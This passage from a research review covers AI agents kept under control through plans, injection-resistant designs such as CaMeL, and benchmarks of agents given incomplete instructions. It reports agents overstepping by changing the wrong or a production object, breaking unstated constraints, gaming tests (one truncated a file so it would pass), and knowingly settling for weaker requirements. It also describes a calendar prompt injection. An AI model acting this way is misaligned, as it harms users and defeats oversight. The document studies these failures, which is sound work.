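In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to John's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, which the user's request settled in advance. But it can change the body of the email in any way, because the body has to come from the calendar.

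Some of the other designs limit how untrusted text can affect a tool call's arguments. To collect a month's invoices, for example, an agent can have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file could get that file included, but it couldn't make the agent send other files. In the "dual LLM" design, one model plans and uses tools without seeing any untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools. The first model can request an email to "the address in that document", and ordinary software fills in the address when the call runs.

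CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a separate layer of software then checks each tool call according to the context and where its data came from. For example, a rule could let the agent pay an account from the landlord's address book but block payment to an account number it found in an email.

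Unlike a fixed list of tool calls, such a rule constrains the arguments. But it checks only where an argument came from, and a detail from a trusted source can still be one the landlord doesn't want. If the engineer sent two genuine invoices, both would pass the check, even if the landlord meant only one of them or was planning to dispute the amount.

A harness could show the user each sensitive call, with its arguments, before running it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but suggest that showing which data feeds into which call could help. The landlord would have more information to judge a request that read "Pay £480 to an account number found in yesterday's email" than one that read "Make a payment".

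They acknowledge that their designs limit the kinds of task an agent can do. Under the strictest design, a customer service agent only picks from a list of ready-made actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results. A fixed plan also stops the agent from responding to legitimate but unexpected information, such as a note from the engineer saying that the invoice was a mistake.

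### Scoring a run against its plan

When nothing enforces the plan, researchers can check the agent's record to see whether it followed the plan. Liu and colleagues did this for 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents. In these runs, four models tried to fix reported problems in real software, mostly the 500 in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

The standard plan had four phases: navigating the files to find the bug, reproducing it with a new test, patching the code, and validating the patch with tests. Liu and colleagues compared this with seven alternatives: no plan, plans that left out a phase, added one or changed the order, and the standard plan with regular reminders.

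Their software assigned the agent's actions to phases and calculated three scores for each run:

- **Plan phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Plan order compliance (POC)** is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Plan phase fidelity (PPF)** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

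Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

An agent that navigates, patches and submits, but skips reproduction and validation, carries out two of the plan's four phases, so its PPC is 0.5. It does those two in the right order, but POC is measured against the full four-phase sequence, so it is also 0.5. The agent adds nothing to the plan, so its PPF is 1. Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, even though it skipped half the plan, including all the testing.

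An agent that goes through all four phases but reproduces the bug before navigating scores 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.91. An agent that follows the whole plan in order but adds one kind of action scores 0.93 overall.

With the standard plan, the four models did as follows on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Issues fixed | Compliance when it fixed the issue | Compliance when it failed |
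|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small almost always followed the four phases in order. It lost points mainly for extra work, such as running the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider useful. The other three models often skipped the reproduction phase. Overall, compliance was about the same whether or not the agent fixed the issue, but on the hardest issues the gap was much larger for GPT-5 mini (0.83 against 0.68) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.88 against 0.64).

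High compliance doesn't prove that the plan made a difference, because the agent might have worked that way anyway. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still tended to go through the same four phases, presumably because of its training. GPT-5 mini kept some of them, while the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. All four models fixed fewer issues without the plan, though the drops were small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

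Changing the plan is a better test of whether it steers the agent. When the plan left out only reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, so the plan had some influence. But when the plan told agents to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards, they often ignored that order and used one that worked better for them. That may have been sensible, and it fits Suchman's account of plans, but a person who had a reason for wanting the new order would not have got it.

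A poor plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it no longer caught its own bad patches. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start and end. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output distracted it from finding the bug.

DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote badly formatted tool calls in 349 runs, and repeated errors eventually ended those runs. The same fault affected 413 runs when the plan only added a summary of the changes at the end. Editing a plan was therefore risky for this model even when the edit had little to do with the repair.

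The standard plan also sometimes hindered the models. Across the four models, there were 96 cases in which a model fixed an issue without the plan but not with it. In 31 of these, the model still failed after repeated runs with the plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch without success. They add that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, which would make it easier to succeed without a plan.

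Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more issues, but it didn't consistently make them follow the plan more closely. DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose by about 0.02, and the scores of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small hardly changed. In DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, compliance fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with training data. Compliance with the plan was 13 per cent lower on average, though this figure comes from only 31 issues, chosen because at least one of the models could fix them with the standard plan. The DeepSeek models in particular tended to keep navigating the code and patching it without validating their patches. If this holds more widely, agents are most likely to skip checks on difficult work, where people probably need those checks most.

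The exact scores are already dated. A leaderboard that BitGN (2026) published in June includes GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, successors to two of the tested models. Newer models may follow plans more closely, or rely more on habits from training.

### Plans that agents write themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in September 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote its own plan and then acted one step at a time. It could refer to the plan but was not forced to follow it. The tasks included software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, web browsing and simulated household chores.

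A run passed the check if every step that the software could match to an action happened in the declared order. Extra actions were allowed, but one missing step meant failure. On the household tasks, on SWE-bench Verified and on one of the two browsing benchmarks, roughly 22 to 45 per cent of runs passed for most models, but Gemma passed on 12 per cent of its SWE-bench runs. Runs on the other browsing benchmark, WebArena, passed more often.

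Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because each added step is another chance to fail. An agent with an independent 85 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete 52 per cent of four-step plans and 32 per cent of seven-step plans. The actual decline was steeper. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain control by writing a more detailed plan.

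These percentages are rough, because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people independently checked 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with each other was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the software was 0.31 and 0.34.

Oota and colleagues then built harnesses that enforced the plan's structure. DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks rose from 48 to 92 per cent with the best of these, and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench. But the harness that reached 92 per cent tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so it also had more attempts.

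The harness that followed one fixed plan is a fairer test of sticking to a plan. With it, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 to 56 per cent on household tasks and from 36 to 37 per cent on SWE-bench, but fell from 47 to 37 per cent on WebArena. Gemma's rose from 15 to 52 per cent on household tasks. Letting the agent revise its plan after each step helped all three models with household tasks, but Qwen and Gemma did better on SWE-bench with a fixed plan. How strictly to hold an agent to its plan therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

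A good-looking plan was also weak evidence of a good result. A model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.181. DeepSeek's plans for the harness that revised them step by step averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Its plans for the harness that tried several plans averaged 2.53 but succeeded 91 per cent of the time in the graded runs. Many grades were close to the maximum, which tends to lower the correlation, and a person might have judged the plans better than the model did. Even so, people who approve a plan because it reads well may learn little about how the work will turn out.

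### Choices within a phase

These audits check only whether an agent followed the plan's phases or steps, so even an agent that complies perfectly can make many choices the plan left open. Suppose a web page crashes when a customer's date of birth is missing. One agent makes the date compulsory, another fills in 1 January 1900 and a third leaves the field blank. All three can navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in that order, earning a perfect compliance score of 1, and their patches would pass a test that checks only whether the page still crashes. But the first patch could lock out existing customers, and the second puts false information in their records.

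Liu and colleagues accept that their phases may omit fine-grained or project-specific actions, but argue that the phases capture the core stages of the work. This simplification is reasonable for measuring compliance but a serious limit for measuring control, since a consequential detail can lie entirely inside the patch. Neither they nor Oota and colleagues tested whether the commitments human reviewers add end up in the code.

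Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score "plan adherence" separately from "tool calling", which covers whether the arguments are valid, whether the conditions for using the tool hold, and whether the agent interprets the output faithfully. An agent can follow its plan and still score badly on tool calling. On 59 records from a web research system, their AI judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human experts had marked. They could not score plan adherence for the coding agent they tested, because its records contained no explicit plan.

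Such judges could probably catch a payment to an account number with a missing digit. They would have a harder time with the landlord's two genuine invoices, since paying either is a valid call and follows the plan. To mark either payment as an error, a judge would need to know which invoice the landlord meant, and that isn't in the plan.

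## Tests of what agents do when instructions are silent

Researchers who build benchmarks avoid the problem of the landlord's two invoices by first writing down exactly what an imaginary user wants. They then leave part of this out of the instruction and watch what the agent does. The task and the scoring stay the same, so a consistent change in the results comes from the change in the instruction.

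### Guessing the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for the routine maintenance of software and servers. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, including the deletion of a production database. They then varied the instruction in three ways:

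- **Clarity of intent** (four levels): how explicitly the user states the action.
- **Certainty of target** (four levels): from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Reach of the damage** (two levels): a contained development area, or a shared production system where a mistake affects others and nobody can undo it.

That gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents worked in isolated containers, and software compared the state of the system before and after each run. An agent acted safely only if it did the intended thing and nothing more. It overstepped if it changed the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed.

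| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

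The paper's abstract reports that agents overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent "of runs", but those figures count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. Neither range shows how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because three-quarters of the prompts deliberately leave the target uncertain.

The share of safe actions fell most when the target was unclear. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9 per cent of actions were safe. At the vaguest level, 8.6 per cent were safe and 75.1 per cent hit the wrong object. The agents had the tools to do the job properly, but they picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the share of safe actions from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

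Signs of high stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5 per cent of runs in the contained setting and 64.0 per cent on production systems. This test is weaker than the other two because it compared only two levels of stakes, but the result was much the same in all five combinations. A human engineer told to delete "the old one" would presumably think harder if it might be the live database.

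Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but they didn't do this consistently for the other two kinds of gap. Claude Code with Haiku, for example, asked in 30.2 per cent of runs when the intent was clearest, 63.1 per cent at the third level and 49.6 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent facing four old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about.

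The harness also affected how often a model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked them in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that it asked more in Codex because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking, though they didn't test this. If they are right, whether a user gets a say in a detail can depend on a software feature the user may not know about.

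All these agents ran with per-action confirmation switched off. With it on, a user could have stopped each command, although people approve most such requests in practice. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and newer ones outperform them. Because the scoring accepts only one action per task, it may count a few defensible alternatives as errors.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

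*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 office and computing tasks. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may open or change) are vague or missing. Each of the five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

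Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately, always against the full version of the task. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

| Instruction | Completed | Complied with constraints | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
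| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, vague or missing goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Vague or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke at least one of the omitted constraints.

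A missing goal, by contrast, is usually easy to notice. One task asks for the number of lines in a file. Without the goal, the instruction only names the file and lists some restrictions, so the agent can't tell what to produce and has a reason to ask. If it guesses and submits a summary, a user who wanted a line count will immediately see the mistake.

An agent can still finish a job when its instructions leave out a constraint, and the result may not show that the agent violated it. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, in two harnesses and with either full or vague constraints. All 12 reports were identical to the last byte, so a reader could not have told that the agent had broken the rules on what it could open in 5 of the runs.

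Agents are less likely to notice that a goal is vague than that it is missing. Huang and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, running in Codex, used tools meant for some other goal in 72.8 per cent of runs with a vague goal, compared with 27.2 per cent of runs with no goal. A few words about the goal often seemed to be enough for the agent to choose one and carry on.

An obvious objection is that these agents lost marks for breaking rules that nobody had told them. They did, and in the published example, an agent that opened a forbidden packet was following its instructions. The full instruction for this meeting-scheduling task forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The version with missing constraints drops the ban and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". It also removes the warning that the packet exposes protected credentials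 and isn't needed.

The 4.7 per cent therefore measures what agents do when the rule is left out, and is not evidence of disobedience. Users who omit the rule will almost certainly get an agent that opens the packet, whether they mind or not, so they have no control over that detail. But the agents were also invited to use the material, so the 73-point drop probably overstates the effect of simply forgetting to mention a constraint.

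Models that did well with full instructions did not always do well with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but came fourth and fifth on average with incomplete instructions.

Having an agent write the plan may not fill these gaps either. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared coding agents' records with a list of what a good plan should contain. Claude Code covered 79.7 per cent of the points about where to change the code and 64.5 per cent of those about how to change it, but only 41.6 per cent of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode scored lower in all three categories, which ranked in the same order. A person approving such a plan would therefore get the least help with constraints and validation, which agents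 are also the least likely to ask about.

### Finding the choice afterwards

Users could leave gaps in the instruction and correct the agent's choices later, provided they can find those choices. That is difficult when the agent doesn't mention the choices it made. *ClarEval* (2026) found this to be the most common failure when coding models get a single ambiguous instruction. For example, a model asked to "clean up" some data may take this to mean deleting every row with a missing value. The cleaned table will look fine, so the user may not notice that rows were deleted.

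Research reports have the same problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, made research questions vaguer by removing the scope, removing the user's preferences, or replacing technical terms with looser ones, such as "enzyme inhibitors" for "COX-2 inhibitors". Given these questions, three research agents wrote reports that met the original need significantly less well. The agents' searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. A reader could therefore check every citation and still miss that the report had answered a somewhat different question.

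These gaps resemble those in real requests. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information that the first lacked, most often the scope.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measured how well tests and reviews expose a hidden choice in code. The benchmark has 40 small programming tasks, each with one choice deliberately left open and two reference programs that resolve it differently. One task is to compute the volume of a sphere, with no instructions for negative radii. For a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51.

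Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the instructions. In 42.7 per cent of these sets, no test distinguished the two reference programs, so passing every test would not show which choice a program had made. Mitsui also had a model review the instruction, code and tests for ten tasks, three times each, to find where the code might depart from what the user wanted. The model named the open choice in only 4 of the 30 reviews.

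When the model reviewed the instruction itself, it named the choice in all 30 reviews. But the reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3 per cent of the points concerned that choice, so somebody would still have to work out which points mattered. Even so, looking for gaps before the work starts seems far more promising than looking for them in the finished product.

Running the same request several times on one model is of limited use for finding what an instruction left open. Mitsui cites a study by Richter and Papadakis in which models tended to settle on one reading of an incomplete instruction and repeat it. In another study that Mitsui cites, two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28 per cent of inputs, and two from different models on 57 per cent. A user would therefore probably find more of the gaps by giving the instruction to two different models.

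### Settling for less than the instruction

Agents can also depart from what an instruction does say. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 coding runs that had passed their benchmarks' tests and found that 1,545 (34.4 per cent) violated a requirement of the task. In one task, a test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another. An agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. Yao and colleagues tried to count only genuine requirements, and reported unclear instructions as defects in the instructions.

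*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies one way this happens. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough. In *specification satisficing*, an agent considers an option that meets a stated requirement but commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

Their example comes from a Python library that converts data. A new function was supposed to use fresh data to repair fields that had failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement, but then chose to merge in all of it, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed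 2 of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types:

- The requirement could mean something else.
- Some of the cases it covers won't arise.
- A weaker version is good enough.
- It conflicts with another requirement.

The first would be a problem for a landlord who adds the line "promise nothing about the boiler", because a system might not treat "we expect to have it replaced by June" as a promise.

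To find such cases, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote code. In a message that appeared to come from the people who wrote the task, they asked each agent where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. GPT-5.6 Luna reported satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, and the question may have prompted some of the reports. AI systems did most of the labelling, and an author checked only the cases where they disagreed. So the counts don't show how often finished code falls short for this reason.

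The agents do this knowingly, in that their reasoning contains both options. But they have also accepted a reason why the second is good enough, which may be why ordinary self-review helps so little. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 44.25 per cent of the 113 tasks without help and at most 46.24 per cent with any of three established methods of self-correction. It passed 50.22 per cent when Wang and Zhang collected its reported departures and then had it check each against the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 53.32 to 57.08 per cent.

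Pretending that the first message came from the task's authors seems to have helped. In single runs, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49.6 per cent of tasks with this pretence and 43.4 per cent when the message asked the same thing directly, which was no better than without help. Scores varied by about 3 points between runs, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The next message told the agent that the first hadn't really come from the task's authors.

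In this experiment the agent checked its own list, and no user saw it. Such a list could also help users, because an entry like "this may overwrite fields that were already correct" is much easier to judge than a few hundred lines of code.

### Asking questions

If agents guess when instructions are silent, the natural remedy is for them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this under favourable conditions, using 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Agents questioned a simulated client who knew all the requirements, and another AI system checked the client's answers. The agents then had to build the software without further help.

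GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 per cent on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every acceptance test on 67 per cent of the jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 and 63 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3 and 60 per cent. Even with a patient client who always knew the answer, the agents missed some of what the client wanted and sometimes failed to build what they had understood.

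Li and colleagues also looked at the original conversations between real clients and freelancers. In conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69.2 per cent of them came up in the first quarter. That supports asking early, but nearly a third came up later. Some of those may be things the client hadn't thought of until there was something to look at, so early questions would have missed them.

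Agents also have to know when to ask. Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-BENCH*, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by giving each run that asked a question the same system's average score with full instructions. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 when the constraints were. The second gain was small because fewer than one run in twenty asked about constraints, though answers would have helped many of those that did. The estimate assumes that the user supplies everything missing, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

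Training can make agents better at judging when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first measure but waste the time of users who had given complete instructions.

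In tests on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew. The extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information. A question helps only if the user can answer it and the answer affects the result. Someone reporting a bug can say what they expected to happen but may not know which file should handle it.

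A badly chosen clarifying question can do harm. Mitsui reports that Richter and Papadakis found that one round of clarification made models settle on a wrong reading more often, in 37 to 77 per cent of cases on one set of tasks. The models based their questions on differences between their drafts. If all the drafts share a mistaken assumption, the model asks about something else, and the user's answer doesn't correct it.

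### Naming the target and recording the choice

Users can also fill some gaps in their instructions themselves. The easiest way is to name the exact object, which raised the share of safe actions in UnderSpecBench from 8.6 to 67.9 per cent. Stating the constraints worked even better in *AM-BENCH*, where agents complied in 98.7 per cent of runs with full instructions. The tool descriptions in those runs also carried warnings, so the result isn't due to the instructions alone. Both methods require the user to know in advance what to specify.

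Mitsui tested a method in which a model first lists the choices that an instruction leaves open. For each choice, the model writes two throwaway programs that resolve it differently, then looks for an input on which their results differ. The person picks the result they want, and the system saves the input and the chosen result as a "decision pin". The pin guides the model when it writes the real program and serves as a test afterwards.

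The method searches for an input because the reference programs may give the same output on an ordinary example. Programs that calculate a sphere's volume but treat negative radii differently will agree on a radius of 3.5, so it takes an input like −2 to force a choice between them. With each of two models, the method found an input that separated the reference programs in 37 of 40 tasks. After excluding inputs that separated them for the wrong reason or that the test couldn't use, 34 tasks remained for one model and 36 for the other.

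When models were given a pinned example, all 210 programs they wrote followed it. That is a fairly easy test, since the example included the answer. On other inputs, pinned examples did no better than a sentence that stated its scope clearly, such as "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError". Vaguer rules sometimes failed. Given the rule that "invalid input" must cause an error, one model wrote some programs that treated two lists of different lengths as valid.

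Pins have a clearer advantage as checks. In one case, a list of twelve rules included one that said a function should accept and return decimals, so that an input of 3.5 gave 29.75. Another rule said to reject input of the wrong type. Given the whole list, both models rejected 3.5. Neither model noticed the conflict in five attempts at reading the rules, but running the recorded example exposed it immediately.

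Checks based on a single example, called pins, can go wrong too. On 703 independently written programs, the pins matched the benchmark's classification 96 to 97 per cent of the time, and some of the mismatches came from errors in the pins. One pin counted an accidental crash as a deliberate decision to report an error.

Mitsui tested pins only on short functions with one open choice each, and didn't measure how much of a person's time they would take. Pins also need something that can be run, such as code, and a letter can't be run. The landlord could save "we hope to replace the boiler" as an approved sentence and "we will replace the boiler by June" as a forbidden one, but someone would still have to judge whether the next letter made the same promise in different words.

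## Experiments in which people review plans before agents act

Benchmarks with incomplete instructions replace the user with a written specification. A real user can notice a gap in a plan and fill it, or can skim the plan and approve it. Several research teams have tested what people do with plans and whether that changes the result.

### Editing plans for everyday tasks

In the largest of these experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people recruited online to complete six errands with an AI assistant in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan, turned each main step into one tool call and ran the calls in order.

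He and colleagues independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could supervise its execution. About half could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the plan ran, while the others had to accept it as it was. About half could supervise the execution by approving each tool call, commenting on it or replacing it with their own, while for the others it ran automatically. The four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people each.

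Everyone started from the same six plans, three correct and three flawed. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell some dollars. The flawed plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant made only one tool call per step, so it never sold the dollars. A user could fix this by splitting the step in two.

The table gives the share of people in each group whose errand ended correctly.

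| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Supervised execution | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

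Editing helped with the currency plan, though most people who could have split the step did not. On average, it made all three of the plans that were already correct worse, and the success rate in the alarm task also fell. Across the six tasks, editing slightly lowered plan quality, and overall success did not differ reliably between the groups.

He and colleagues had expected editing plans to make people more critical. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and counted trust as *calibrated* if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibration was 50 or 51 per cent in all four groups. People trusted nearly every plan, so their trust was mostly calibrated only when the plan was perfect. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan.

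This measure is a bit harsh. The credit card plan counted as flawed because it omitted a step for looking up the full card number, yet the assistant still completed that task for 78 per cent of the people who left everything to it. People who trusted the plan were therefore usually right about the outcome but were scored as miscalibrated. The flaw in the currency plan was also a matter of format, and readers could recognise it only if they remembered from the tutorial how the assistant turned steps into tool calls. The low scores may therefore be due less to careless reading than to the difficulty of predicting what an agent will do with a plan.

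### A correct plan and the wrong trip

In the most revealing of the six tasks, the user wanted a week of sightseeing in Japan that included the Nara deer park on 4 October, with hotels for at most 10,000 yen a night. The plan was for the assistant to draw up itineraries, ask the user to choose one, and then book hotels. He et al. gave this plan full marks.

During execution, the assistant often chose an itinerary itself. Its choice did not match the request, and it then booked hotels for the wrong route. The trip came out right for only 3 to 6 per cent of people when execution was automatic, compared with 22 to 23 per cent when they supervised it. Editing the plan made no difference, and probably could not have, since the plan already left the choice of route to the user. Automatic execution gave the user no chance to make that choice.

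Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who could have stopped the wrong selection ended up with a wrong result. To catch the error, they had to compare the selected route with the original request when the assistant asked for their approval. Most people in all four groups also misjudged whether the finished trip was correct.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are dated. Even with a perfect plan, it failed in about a third of runs, nearly always because it filled in a wrong argument or couldn't produce a valid tool call. A current model would make far fewer such mistakes and would probably notice the date of the visit to the deer park. But if two routes both satisfy the request, and one spends most of the week in Tokyo and the other in Kyoto, even a better model can't predict which the traveller would enjoy more without asking or already having information about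 the traveller. Where in the process to involve the person therefore matters as much as it did in 2025.

Editing plans and supervising their execution also increased people's workload. Those who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who supervised were less confident in the execution. Despite this lower confidence, they were no better at judging when to trust the results.

### Plans that look right

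He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they seemed plausible. Each plan was clear and numbered, and it covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compares the plans people prefer with the plans that help them answer questions. It reviews 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked for notable works by the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for Stanton's "major films", and a nearly identical one was to look for the "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second plan, but those who used it answered correctly only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the first. Five people using the second plan searched for "biggest box office hit" and landed on an irrelevant page about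 the film *John Carter*.

In other cases, a sensible plan failed because the search tool returned the wrong page, which a closer reading of the plan would not have revealed. The people in this study carried out the plans themselves, so its numbers do not apply directly to agents. But someone who delegates the work sees less of the execution, so they have fewer chances to notice that a good-looking plan is failing.

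### How developers review plans

Software developers have more practice at reviewing plans, and they often do it quickly. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners whom they had recruited through their own professional networks. Six described skimming plans, limiting their review time or simply approving them. One read at most a page before accepting a plan, and once lost 30 minutes during deployment because of a section they had skipped. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result.

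That can be a reasonable way to spend limited attention. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. But another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen its design in the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), another interview study, distinguishes four ways in which developers oversee agents: giving instructions beforehand, planning together, monitoring the work live and reviewing it afterwards. Felder and colleagues note that the study's interviewees rarely monitored agents live, and that some assumed the agent would follow the plan so that they could spend less effort reviewing code. If a developer skims the plan because the code is still to come, and then skims the code because the plan looked good, they have not properly reviewed either.

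Even a careful reader would have missed some problems. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection that was impossible because of a network restriction, which was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head", where neither the agent nor the reviewer can look them up.

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that changes what a plan contains and how people respond to it. The agent has to list its assumptions with the evidence for each, and explain unusual decisions along with the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for checking the work, and the tool hides technical detail until the reader opens it. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion before they send the plan back or accept it.

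Sixteen developers tried Waypoint on one task and an agent's own plan mode on another. Eight used Claude Code and eight used Codex. The tasks were new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of the developers knew. One feature let people restore deleted bookmarks from a bin, and the other let them reorder and pin bookmarks in a list. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan, and the agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

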